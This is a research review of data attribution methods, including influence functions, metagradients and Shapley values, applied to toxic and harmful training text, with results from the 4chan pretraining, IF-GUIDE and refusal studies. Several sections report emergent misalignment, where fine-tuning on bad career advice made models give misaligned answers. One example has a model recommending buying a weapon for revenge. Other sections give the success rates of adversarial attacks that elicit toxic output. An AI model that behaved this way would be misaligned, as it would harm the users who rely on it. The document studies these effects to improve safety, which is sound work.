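Another approach, called unrolling, follows a text's effect through the rest of training. Training on the text shifts the model's parameters slightly, and every later step changes that shift. With simple gradient descent, each later step multiplies the shift by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian at that step. Tracking the shift to the end of training gives the text's effect on the finished model without assuming that training reached a minimum.

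Exact unrolling requires the model's state at every training step. Bae and colleagues avoid this by dividing training into a few segments and treating the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. Under this approximation, after K steps of fine-tuning at learning rate η, about exp(−ηKσ) of a pretraining text's effect remains in a direction with curvature σ. If ηK is 10, about 90% remains where the curvature is 0.01 and almost none where it is 1. The multi-stage formula gives the same pattern, but here it comes from the length and learning rate of the training run instead of an imaginary penalty. Bae and colleagues needed only six saved versions of each model in their experiments, though the largest model had just 120 million parameters.

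*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole training run as a function. Its inputs are choices made before training, such as the weight of each text, and its output is a measurement of the finished model. The metagradient is the gradient of this function, and the paper's algorithm, REPLAY, calculates it exactly by working backwards from the last training step. REPLAY saves only a few training states and repeats parts of the training to recover the others.

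When the inputs are the weights given to each training text, the metagradient is the exact influence function for that particular run. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, tested it by removing random sets of examples from the fine-tuning data of Gemma-2B. When they removed 1% of the examples, their predictions of the model's loss correlated at 0.97 with the actual loss after retraining. Earlier methods, including one based on EK-FAC, did no better than guessing.

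Calculating one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, but it scores every training text at once. Li and colleagues trained each of their twelve 4chan models in under 12 hours on 16 processors. At the same rate, a metagradient for one behaviour would take at most about 60 hours, less than half the 144-hour maximum for training all twelve models. A developer would need a separate metagradient for each behaviour, such as toxicity, refusal or capability. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) develops a compressed version for many measurements.

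Metagradients also require smooth training, meaning that doubling a small change in a text's weight roughly doubles its effect. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often gives infinite or useless metagradients, so they had to adjust details such as the network's width and the scale of its outputs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also found that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe. A developer might therefore have to measure a text's effect on a slightly different model from the one it plans to release.

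In principle, metagradients suit the 4chan question well, because a training run can include both pretraining and DPO and end with a measure of safety. Nobody seems to have calculated metagradients for this purpose.

### Influence at the current dose

All these methods estimate a slope, meaning the effect of a small change to the current mix of training text. Even an exact slope can mislead when the change is large. Ilyas and Engstrom predicted the effect of removing 1% of the data almost perfectly but did worse at 20%, because the true effect is not linear.

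Li and colleagues' DPO results show how much this can matter for toxic text. Each change below is relative to the row above it, and a negative number means the extra 4chan text made the corrected model less toxic.

| Share of 4chan text | ToxiGen after DPO | Change | RealToxicityPrompts after DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.86 | – | 29.67 | – |
| 5% | 33.91 | −4.95 | 19.85 | −9.82 |
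| 10% | 27.45 | −6.46 | 13.02 | −6.83 |
| 15% | 26.88 | −0.57 | 13.19 | +0.17 |
| 20% | 29.34 | +2.46 | 15.97 | +2.78 |

On ToxiGen, the second addition of 4chan text helped most, the third made almost no difference and the fourth was harmful. On RealToxicityPrompts, the benefit ended one step earlier. The smallest changes may be noise, but the pattern is similar on both tests. The same 4chan post could therefore score as helpful in a model trained on little 4chan text and as harmful in one trained on a lot.

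Extrapolating from a slope can produce large errors. Between 5% and 10%, each extra percentage point of 4chan text lowered ToxiGen toxicity by about 1.3 points. At that rate, a model trained on 20% 4chan text would score about 14.5, roughly half its actual score of 29.34. Developers can reduce such errors by changing the training mix in small steps and recalculating the influence scores after each one. Engstrom and colleagues did this when choosing fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, and raised its accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks from 35.2% to 36.7%.

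The value of a text can also depend on when the model sees it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that literature had more influence early in pretraining, while scientific and technical text became more influential later. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions that the examples with the most influence so far may not be the best ones to train on next.

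A slope can have the opposite sign from the value of the whole source. At 20%, the last addition of 4chan text had made the model more toxic, so the forum would probably get a harmful influence score. But a developer who dropped the forum because of that score, instead of using somewhat less of it, would take the model back to 0%, where its ToxiGen score was 9.52 points worse.

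## What have influence scores found about harmful text?

Several studies have scored the influence of harmful text and then retrained the model to check the scores. Their results show that simply deleting the worst-scoring text often achieves little. Most of the studies scored fine-tuning examples and looked for text that makes a model worse, and none measured how much pretraining text makes a model easier to control later.

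### Deleting the highest-scoring documents

*IF-GUIDE* is the only study of this kind that scored pretraining text. The researchers trained Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, on one billion tokens of web text. They averaged the gradients of toxic continuations from RealToxicityPrompts and used the result to score each training document by how much it promoted toxic writing in general. Then they deleted the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch.

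Deleting up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%, and deleting half of them lowered it by only 33%, so the method did not really locate the toxic text. Deleting half also made the model much worse at ordinary text. Its perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave it just as uncertain, rose by 21%.

The researchers noticed that high-scoring documents were full of harmless tokens, such as punctuation and the word "the", which make toxic continuations more likely only because they make all English more likely. Documents are also thousands of tokens long, so a single score can obscure a short abusive passage or mark the whole document as harmful because of it.

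### Three repairs

To correct for common words, the researchers also averaged the gradients of harmless continuations and subtracted that average from the toxic average. Text that promotes both kinds of continuation equally then scores close to zero.

They also scored individual tokens, which is straightforward because a document's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses. A token counted as toxic if its score was in the top 1%. They ranked documents by how many toxic tokens they contained and how high those tokens scored, then worked down the ranking, selecting each toxic token and its immediate neighbours until they had 2% of the corpus.

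The last repair changed what happens to the selected tokens. Instead of deleting them, the researchers trained the model to avoid them, by minimising

−Σ log p(other tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. Ordinary training has a minus sign in front of both sums, so it raises every such probability. When λ is 0, the model learns nothing from predicting the selected tokens. When λ is 1, training lowers their probabilities as strongly as it raises the others.

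The researchers trained several models this way and compared them with other methods. The table gives their results for Pythia-1B. Its toxicity column shows the share of prompts for which the Detoxify classifier rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.74 | 50.9% |
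| Filtering with Detoxify | 35.7% | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 43.3% | 19.14 | 54.4% |
| Reward model guiding each word choice | 13.8% | not reported | 52.2% |
| Penalty on selected tokens | 6.5% | 22.22 | 46.4% |
| Penalty, then DPO | 4.8% | 22.59 | 45.8% |

The penalty removed far more toxicity than filtering or DPO, but it made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The penalised model has a billion parameters but did worse than an untreated model with 410 million, which had a perplexity of 20.80. The researchers expect this loss to shrink with more training data, but they lacked the resources to test that. The penalised model was still less toxic in a fairer comparison, against the 410-million-parameter model after DPO. That smaller model produced toxic continuations for 40.3% of prompts, at a perplexity of 21.23.

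The method was also sensitive to its settings. In the 410-million-parameter model, selecting only the toxic tokens left 43% of prompts with a toxic continuation. Adding one neighbour on each side reduced this to 9%, but adding two raised it to 45%. Raising λ above 1 made training unstable, and the models tended to repeat the same tokens endlessly. This may be because the model can keep lowering its loss by pushing the probabilities of the selected tokens ever closer to zero.

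Scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours on one processor with Llama-3.2-1B. With Pythia-160M as a stand-in and some other shortcuts, it took 7.5 hours. The choice of stand-in changed the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by at most 4.5 percentage points. Even so, the researchers do not yet consider the method practical for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Toxic text as a negative example

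The penalty works only if the developer has toxic text to penalise. In the experiments with λ on the 410-million-parameter model, 57.5% of prompts led to a toxic continuation after ordinary training, about 26% when training ignored the selected tokens, and about 9% when training penalised them. Roughly a third of the total improvement therefore came from using the tokens as negative examples.

The model that ignored those tokens still read them as context for predicting later ones. The researchers never deleted only the selected 2%, so the comparison doesn't show how a model would behave if it had never seen those tokens.

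This makes it harder to give the text a single value. An abusive post with a high score for promoting toxicity may seem worth removing, but the same score makes it a good candidate for the penalty. In the notation V(S, A), the set of sources S would have to record both whether each source was included in pretraining and how the developer used it.

### Is a model safer without a toxicity direction?

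*IF-GUIDE* argues that a model is safer if it never learns toxic concepts. Li and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that a model is easier to correct if it has a clear internal direction for toxicity. Both papers report experiments that support their arguments.

*IF-GUIDE* compared the predictions forming at each layer of the penalised Pythia-1B, the untreated model and a model trained with DPO, using 426 prompts for which the untreated model predicted a toxic word. In the untreated and DPO models, toxic words began to gain probability around the tenth layer. DPO reduced their final probability only from 0.16 to 0.13. In the penalised model, their average probability did not exceed 0.004 in any layer.

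The penalised models also resisted attacks better. An automated search for character strings that provoke toxic output succeeded 22% of the time against the penalised 410-million-parameter model, and 39% to 43% of the time against the untreated and DPO versions. Li and colleagues used the same kind of attack to elicit answers to harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded 82% of the time against their 10% 4chan model and 80% against the clean one. The toxic text gave no protection by itself, and the 4chan model had a small advantage only after strong steering.

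But the penalised model has a toxicity direction, which the researchers estimated by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on toxic prompts. Adding this direction to the activations changed nothing, while subtracting it gave every prompt a toxic continuation. Some of that output may have been gibberish, since the models that broke down during training also scored as highly toxic. The direction therefore seems to suppress abuse. A model that does this has presumably learned to recognise abuse, which is much of what Li and colleagues wanted from the 4chan posts.

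Both teams trained on toxic text, and they disagree only over whether a model should learn to imitate it before a developer corrects the model, or learn to avoid it from the start. Another result from *IF-GUIDE* suggests that imitation first may raise perplexity less. When the researchers applied the penalty to models that had already finished ordinary pretraining, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, while perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. They didn't try this on a model pretrained on clean text, so the toxic text may not be the reason perplexity rose so little.

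One experiment could settle most of this. It would pretrain four models on the same base corpus and add to each a forum's worth of text:

- polite forum posts
- abusive posts, with ordinary training
- abusive posts, which the model reads but does not learn to predict
- abusive posts, with the penalty

The researchers would then apply the same DPO and the same range of steering strengths to all four models. They would compare the models' toxicity at equal capability, attack them with adversarial prompts, and repeat the tests after some harmless fine-tuning. The results would support Li and colleagues if the model with ordinary training on abuse were the least toxic, whereas prevention would be the better policy if the penalised model were. If both were less toxic than the model trained on polite posts, the abusive text would be useful for safety either way.

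Researchers have already run part of this experiment. After DPO, Pythia-1B produced toxic continuations for 43.3% of prompts with ordinary pretraining and 4.8% with penalised pretraining, which favours the penalty. However, the researchers didn't apply DPO to the models trained on filtered text. Filtering without DPO had already lowered the figure to 35.7%, so filtering followed by DPO might have produced less toxicity than ordinary pretraining followed by DPO, contrary to what the 4chan experiment would predict.

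### Bad advice that spreads

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving wrong advice about cars, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether every piece of bad advice contributes equally to this effect.

Researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each, on subjects ranging from gender roles to chest pain. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 9, and anything below 3 counted as misaligned. It rated more than 95% of the answers as aligned before the fine-tuning and about 45% as misaligned afterwards.

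The researchers scored each example's influence on misaligned answers, removed a fifth of the examples and retrained. For comparison, they ranked the same examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and replies. They trained 12 models for each filtering experiment.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
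| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

Removing the least influential examples of bad advice made the model worse. These examples were still harmful when a model trained only on them, but they apparently diluted the effect of the more harmful ones.

The scores were informative across the whole range. When the researchers trained models on a tenth of the data at a time, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. But removing the most influential fifth was a weak safety measure, since the model still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. A developer who knew the advice was bad would do better to remove all of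 it.

### Why offensiveness is a poor guide

The most influential examples in this study contain absurd advice. One tells someone returning from a career break to claim to have been working undercover for an intelligence agency. Another tells a marketing strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. Among the least influential is a reply that recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. None of these examples contains abuse for a toxicity filter to detect.

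Paulo and colleagues also had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and potential for harm. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate. Selecting training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence, and researchers do not yet know what makes an example influential.

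Influence scores can be slightly better than a classifier at choosing which text to remove, even when the classifier is better at recognizing bad text. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for the influence scores. Yet removing the fifth of the data that the influence scores picked lowered misalignment slightly more than filtering with WildGuard did. *IF-GUIDE* makes a similar comparison for pretraining text. When training of the 410-million-parameter model simply ignored the tokens with high influence, about 26% of prompts led to a toxic continuation, compared with 33.4% after filtering with Detoxify. Detoxify also scored the output, which should have favored its own filter.

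Influence scores measure a text's effect on a particular model, which can differ from how offensive the text is. A model may learn almost nothing new from the thousandth post with the same slur, while a politely worded lie about careers can make it more likely to give careless answers about medicine.

The same example can also matter more to one model than to another, and a fixed rating of the text can't predict that difference. Influence scores from most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6 on automotive advice, and some correlations were negative on career and educational advice. Random seeds explain only a little of this disagreement, because scores from repeated runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data using another model's scores, the filtering still tended to work, but less well than with OLMo's own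 scores.

This seems to conflict with the success of small stand-ins in *IF-GUIDE*. The tasks may explain the difference. Separating abuse from ordinary web text is fairly easy, and different models probably agree on most cases. Ranking thousands of pieces of bad advice requires much finer distinctions. If toxic text helps DPO in similarly subtle ways, a small model's scores may not identify which texts help a large one.

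### Scoring text against a concept

Ordinary influence scores are computed for particular replies, so they can be high for training text that merely shares a topic or some wording with those replies. *Concept Influence* replaces the reply with a direction in the model's activations, such as one associated with an "evil" persona. A training example scores highly if training on it would strengthen activation along that direction.

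In one case, the researchers asked a fine-tuned model about getting revenge. It recommended buying a weapon and added remarks about identity checks and free-speech law. The training text with the highest ordinary influence scores for this reply involved legal terms, tax relief and food. When the researchers measured influence on the concept instead, the top themes were historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. These themes fit the persona better, but a developer who filtered by them could remove honest writing about slavery along with the bigotry.

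The researchers tested the scores on four datasets, which mixed good examples with extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic, respectively. After filtering and retraining, the concept scores changed the persona more reliably than ordinary influence scores did. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on all the code data left its "evil" rating near 1%, but training on a small subset with high scores made the rating about ten times as high. As with the bad advice, some of the milder examples seem to have diluted the effect of the worst ones.

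A faster method skips the gradients and measures how strongly each text activates the direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, instead of the nearly 20 minutes the full calculation took. It worked well when the training text resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic, where nothing in the text looks evil.

The low-compute method did best on real data. OpenAssistant is a public set of human-written conversations, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the low-compute method ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Some of that difference in "evil" scores may come from the smaller amount of training, because the score rose with more data.

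All these methods need a model that already represents the concept well. If Li and colleagues are right, a model pretrained on clean text has only an indistinct direction for toxicity. Scores based on that direction might then be least reliable in the clean-text model, which a developer would want to compare with one trained on 4chan.

### Changing what refusal examples teach

The clearest evidence that finding an influential example and deleting it are separate problems comes from work on refusals. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* scored fine-tuning examples for their influence on refusals in OLMo2-7B. It then took a small set predicted to promote refusal most and tested three changes: deleting the examples, doubling their weight and rewriting their replies. It did the same to random examples. The table shows the resulting safety scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Higher scores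 are safer, and the unmodified training data gave 0.841.

| Change to the examples | Examples that should promote refusal most | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Replies rewritten as refusals | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Replies rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples that should promote refusal, according to their influence scores, made the model slightly less safe, and deleting them did less damage than deleting random ones. The scores therefore failed to predict the effects of adding or removing text. But rewriting the same examples to comply did far more damage than rewriting random ones, so the scores had identified examples through which the model was easy to influence.

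Rewriting replies as refusals also made the model refuse too often on XSTest, a test that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its score dropped from 0.516 to 0.252. On another set of harmless requests, however, its score rose from 0.644 to 0.764.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried many attribution methods on OLMo's fine-tuning data to study more ordinary habits. Here too, removing the examples responsible and retraining changed most of the behaviours they tested very little, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. This may be because thousands of other examples each teach the same habit a little. The bad-advice experiments may have shown larger effects because they used small datasets with a single theme.

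An example can also influence refusals on unrelated subjects. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* examined 200 fine-tuning pairs for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. The researchers fitted a simple formula that predicts refusal from 75 internal features, then measured how one training step on each pair would change it. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal. It also shifted the formula towards predicting refusal for requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups, and towards predicting compliance for copyright questions.

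These findings describe the formula, which only roughly approximates the language model. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, the formula's predictions of whether the model would refuse were correct 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

The researchers nevertheless used it to flag pairs with unintended effects, and people reviewed the flagged pairs. Fine-tuning without the pairs that the reviewers rejected raised the share of correct decisions from 79.5% to 84.0%, mostly because the model refused fewer harmless requests. That is a gain of nine requests out of 200 from a single training run, and the researchers did not compare it with the effect of removing random pairs. Before any of this fine-tuning, the model decided correctly 85.0% of the time, though it refused only 74% of the harmful requests, compared with 96% afterwards.

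## What Shapley value does a toxic source receive?

An influence score estimates what would happen if a developer gave one text slightly more weight. A Shapley value divides a final result among everything that contributed to it. A toxic source's share therefore depends on what counts as a contributor. In the 4chan experiment, the forum's value can be positive or negative depending on whether post-training is treated as a contributor or as a fixed condition.

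### The formula and its four axioms

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. In data valuation, the players are usually n sources, and V(S) is the score of a model trained on a set S of them. The value of source i is

φᵢ = Σ w(S) × [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)], where w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The sum covers every set S that leaves out source i, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The square brackets contain the source's marginal contribution, which is the change in the score from adding i to S. The n sources can be ordered in n! ways, and w(S) is the fraction of those orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i. The value is therefore the source's average marginal contribution over all orders. These orders are not training schedules, and the developer trains a fresh model for each set in the usual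 way.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-DataShapley*, describe the four properties, or axioms, that make the formula attractive for sharing money or credit:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole gain, V(all sources) − V(no sources).
- Symmetry: two sources that contribute equally to every set receive the same value.
- Null player: a source that never changes the score receives zero.
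- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, a source's value is the sum of its values for those two.

No other formula satisfies all four. The leave-one-out value uses only one of the comparisons in the sum, V(all sources) − V(all sources except i). Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, treat the Shapley and leave-one-out values as averages of marginal contributions with different weights. The Shapley value gives every set size the same total weight, while the leave-one-out value puts all the weight on the largest set. If two archives hold the same text and a model needs only one of them, each has a leave-one-out value of zero, even though removing both would make the model worse. The Shapley value splits the benefit equally between them.

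### Toxic text and steering as players

This example calculates Shapley values using only the published results of Li and colleagues, who did not calculate any themselves. The two players are the 4chan text in the 10% model and weak steering. The score is how far ToxiGen toxicity falls below 41.40, the level of the clean model without correction.

| Players present | ToxiGen toxicity | Score |
|---|---|---|
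| Neither | 41.40 | 0 |
| 4chan text | 49.50 | −8.10 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | +5.10 |
| Both | 16.25 | +25.15 |

Two players can arrive in two orders. The text contributes −8.10 when it comes first and 20.05 when it comes after steering, because it then raises the score from 5.10 to 25.15. Its Shapley value is the average, (−8.10 + 20.05) / 2, or 5.98. Steering contributes 5.10 when it comes first and 33.25 when it comes second, so its value is 19.18. Apart from rounding, the two values add up to 25.15, as the efficiency property requires.

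The separate effects of the text and steering add up to −3.00, so 28.15 points of the joint score come from combining them. With two players, the Shapley value always gives each half of this interaction. The equal split follows from the axioms, whatever toxic text and steering actually do inside the model.

The leave-one-out values are 20.05 for the text and 33.25 for steering. They add up to 53.30, more than twice the actual improvement, because each includes the whole interaction. That makes them unsuitable for dividing a fixed sum, but they are useful for measuring what the developer would lose by dropping either one.

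### Post-training as part of the setting

Developers normally post-train a model before releasing it, so they may prefer to treat post-training as fixed. The text is then the only player, and its Shapley value equals its leave-one-out value. The next table compares the two versions of the game for three corrections and both sets of openings.

| Correction | ToxiGen, correction is a player | ToxiGen, correction always applied | RealToxicityPrompts, correction is a player | RealToxicityPrompts, correction always applied |
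|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak steering | +5.98 | +20.05 | −5.10 | +4.74 |
| DPO | +1.66 | +11.41 | +0.86 | +16.65 |
| SFT | −3.23 | +1.65 | −6.36 | +2.22 |

The toxic text has a positive Shapley value in all six cases where the correction is fixed, but in only three of the six where the correction is a player. With weak steering, changing the test is enough to change the sign. The models are the same throughout, so these sign changes come entirely from how the valuer sets up the game.

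Treating the correction as fixed is more useful for deciding what to put in a corpus. When the correction is a player, half of the text's value comes from the toxicity it adds to an uncorrected model, which most users will never see. A developer who also publishes the raw model has more reason to count that added toxicity, but reporting the raw and corrected models separately would be clearer than averaging them.

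Another possibility is to count only the orders that match the real sequence of events. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) discusses Shapley values that restrict the orders in this way, and *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) applies the idea to data that arrives in stages. Each source receives its average contribution when everything from earlier stages is already present. Because pretraining comes before steering, the 4chan text would always come first. Its value would be −8.10, and steering would get 33.25. Steering therefore gets all the credit for the combination, even though following the chronology sounds reasonable.

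### The clean text as a player

So far the C4 text has also been part of the setting. An owner of some of that text might object, since it contributed to the model too. If C4 and the 4chan text are the players and weak steering is fixed, the formula requires scores for two more models, one trained only on 4chan, which Li and colleagues had no reason to build, and one trained on nothing.

An untrained model writes gibberish, so we can assume its toxicity score is 0. If the steered 4chan-only model's score is x, the forum's Shapley value is (−x + 20.05) / 2. This is positive if x is below 20.05 and negative if x is above it, so whether the forum gets credit or blame would depend on the toxicity of a model that nobody would want to use.

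Diehl and Wilson identify this as a general weakness. A learning method may have no sensible definition for very small sets of data, so the valuer must choose how to handle them, for example by simplifying the model or treating it as untrained. These choices leave the final model unchanged but can shift value between sources. One widely used software package ignores sets of fewer than five data points by default. Diehl and Wilson also show that a valuer acting in bad faith can, with little effort, search through defensible scoring rules for one that favours a chosen group.

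Efficiency, which requires the sources' values to sum to the total gain, causes a further problem for safety scores. If the untrained model scores 0 for toxicity and the steered 10% model scores 16.25, the total gain is −16.25. The sources must then share a loss, even though training on them made the model useful. A safety value therefore needs a sensible starting point, such as a model trained on a base collection that the developer intends to keep.

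### A separate capability value

The same game can be scored by prediction error. The clean model's loss was 2.60. It rose to 2.62 with the 4chan text alone, 2.63 with steering alone, and 2.65 with both. Counting a fall in loss as positive, the text contributes −0.02 whether it is added before or after steering, so its Shapley value is −0.02. Steering's is −0.03, and the two have no visible interaction. The text's capability value is the same with DPO in place of steering and about −0.03 with SFT. Differences this small are imprecise because the published losses have only two decimal places.

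The text improved safety but made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and keeping the two values separate shows both effects. Combining them requires deciding how much toxicity is as bad as a given increase in loss. With steering as a player, the combined value is zero if an extra 0.01 of loss is as bad as about 3 points of ToxiGen toxicity. With steering held fixed, the combined value is zero if that loss is as bad as about 10 points.

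*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and Heymann, 2025) presents a way to check how much such weights matter. The method represents each piece of data as a point in a space where every scoring rule corresponds to a direction. Changing the weights changes the direction, and a robustness measure shows how far the data values would shift. A developer who gives toxic text a single combined value could use this method to check whether a small change in the weights would reverse its ranking.

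### Several forums with the same kind of text

The DPO results at different doses show how a source's Shapley and leave-one-out values can differ. Suppose the 4chan text in the 20% model came in equal quarters from four owners with interchangeable archives, and DPO is held fixed. The published doses rise in equal percentage steps rather than equal amounts of text, so they only approximate adding the archives one at a time.

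| Archives included | ToxiGen after DPO | Total gain | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.91 | 4.95 | +4.95 | +4.95 |
| 2 | 27.45 | 11.41 | +5.71 | +6.46 |
| 3 | 26.88 | 11.98 | +3.99 | +0.57 |
| 4 | 29.34 | 9.52 | +2.38 | −2.46 |

When all four archives are included, each has a positive Shapley value, even though removing any one of them would make the model safer. Because the archives are interchangeable, they share the remaining benefit equally, including whichever one pushed the total above the best dose. A developer who kept every source with a positive Shapley value would therefore keep one archive too many. Shapley values divide credit for the text already in use, so leave-one-out values are a better guide to whether to drop an archive.

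### Estimating the value with many sources

A game with two players has only four sets to test, but each extra player doubles the number, so sixteen sources form 65,536 sets. If each training run took 12 hours, about the upper limit for the 4chan models, testing the sets one after another would take almost 90 years.

The usual shortcut is to sample orders at random. The developer draws an order, adds the sources one by one, records each change in the score and repeats. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) samples 64 orders, uses small stand-in models and stores every result so it never trains on the same set twice. With 16 sources, this takes at most 961 training runs.

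The Shapley value of toxic text is hard to estimate by sampling because the text's contribution varies so much from one order to another. In the game with weak steering, the contribution is either −8.10 or 20.05. The true value is 5.98, and an average over 64 random orders would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, even without noise from training. In the game with DPO, the true value is only 1.66 and the standard error would be about 1.2 points, so the estimate could have the wrong sign.

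Another shortcut is to stop adding sources once further contributions become negligible and count the rest as zero. This works when each new source adds less than the one before. It could miss a source that has little effect until it is combined with a particular other source, and toxic text may be such a source.

Developers can also group the data. Sun and colleagues keep the members of one group separate and treat every other group as a single player. If 100 sources form ten equal groups, each calculation has 19 players instead of 100. A coarser version values only whole groups, which takes much less computation, but a "toxic text" group could combine a hate forum with an archive that documents hate speech, and the two might affect a model quite differently.

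### Very large numbers of sources

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, worked out what happens to one source's value as the number of other sources grows. Under their assumptions, with I sources in total, the value approaches

(size of the source / average size) × c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I

Here c measures how the score would change if the overall mix moved slightly towards that source. The last factor is about 0.052 for 100 sources and 0.0075 for 1,000, so a typical value shrinks to about a seventh. Smaller values need more precise estimates. The paper proves that the relative error is small if the number of sampled orders grows faster than I² / (log I)². That expression is about 470 for 100 sources and 21,000 for 1,000. The requirement is cautious, and in the paper's simulation the estimates improved faster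 than the theory predicts.

Under this formula, Shapley values look much more like influence scores. Most random sets of many sources have nearly the same mix as the whole corpus, so c is a slope at the current dose. Like an influence score, it can be a poor guide to the effect of large changes.

The analysis assumes that the other sources are independent draws from one population and that the score depends smoothly on the proportions of different kinds of text. Under the second assumption, doubling the whole corpus does not change the score. The formula therefore assumes that only the share of toxic text matters, not the amount, but experiments have not yet settled this for language models.

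### Shapley values from a single training run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining altogether. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats each training step as a small game whose players are the texts in that step's batch. The score is the change in the model's loss on some validation text. Because one step changes the model very little, the researchers replace the true change with a straight-line approximation. A text's value for the step is then

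η × ∇L(validation text) · ∇L(training text)

where η is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the text lowers the validation loss and the value is positive. In this approximation, the score of any set is simply the sum of its members' contributions, so there is no need to average over orders. Adding up the values from every step gives the text's value for the whole run.

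A more precise version adds a term for interactions within the batch, which divides the value among similar texts when a batch contains many of them. Storing a separate gradient for each text would be slow, so Wang and colleagues calculate the products from quantities that ordinary training already produces. The simple version takes hardly longer than normal training, and the more precise version takes about twice as long.

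The researchers tested the method by training GPT-2 small on text from the Pile. About 16% of the training texts had negative values. When they removed these texts and trained again, the model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. A text's value could also change during training. When the validation text was about mathematics, general web pages had positive values for the first few steps, then negative values that eventually approached zero.

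This speed limits what the method can show about controllability, because the validation score has to exist during training and each text gets credit only for the immediate change it causes. If a forum post makes the raw model more toxic but later makes DPO work better, its pretraining value reflects only the harm.

Continuing the calculation through DPO wouldn't solve this. DPO lowered ToxiGen toxicity by 22.05 points in the 10% model and by 2.54 points in the clean one. If the validation score were a smooth measure of toxicity, the method would attribute the whole reduction to the preference pairs, because the DPO batches contain no forum posts. The result would resemble the chronological game, in which the 4chan text is credited only with raising toxicity.

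The original method also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers mostly train language models with Adam, an optimiser that scales each update using earlier gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the values of the same data under both optimisers by retraining, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets of values. Values based on retraining vary from run to run, so noise may explain some of the disagreement. But values designed for plain gradient descent also predicted the effect of individual Adam steps less well than values designed for Adam.

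The Adam version's values correlated above 0.99 with the measured effects of single training steps, and training ran at about 95% of its normal speed. This is good evidence that the method values each step correctly, but it doesn't test whether the values predict what a finished model would do without a source. In a retraining test on film reviews, accuracy was 88.8% after removing the lowest-valued 10% of examples and 87.0% after removing a random 10%. The language models in these tests had at most 124 million parameters.

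### Valuing preference data

Post-training data may be easier to value than pretraining text. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) studies DPO and related methods, which adjust how probable each reply is relative to a starting model. With perfect training, the changes in log-probability from separate sources add up. If one source raises a reply's log-probability by 2 and another lowers it by 1, training on both raises it by 1, apart from a constant shared by all replies to the same prompt.

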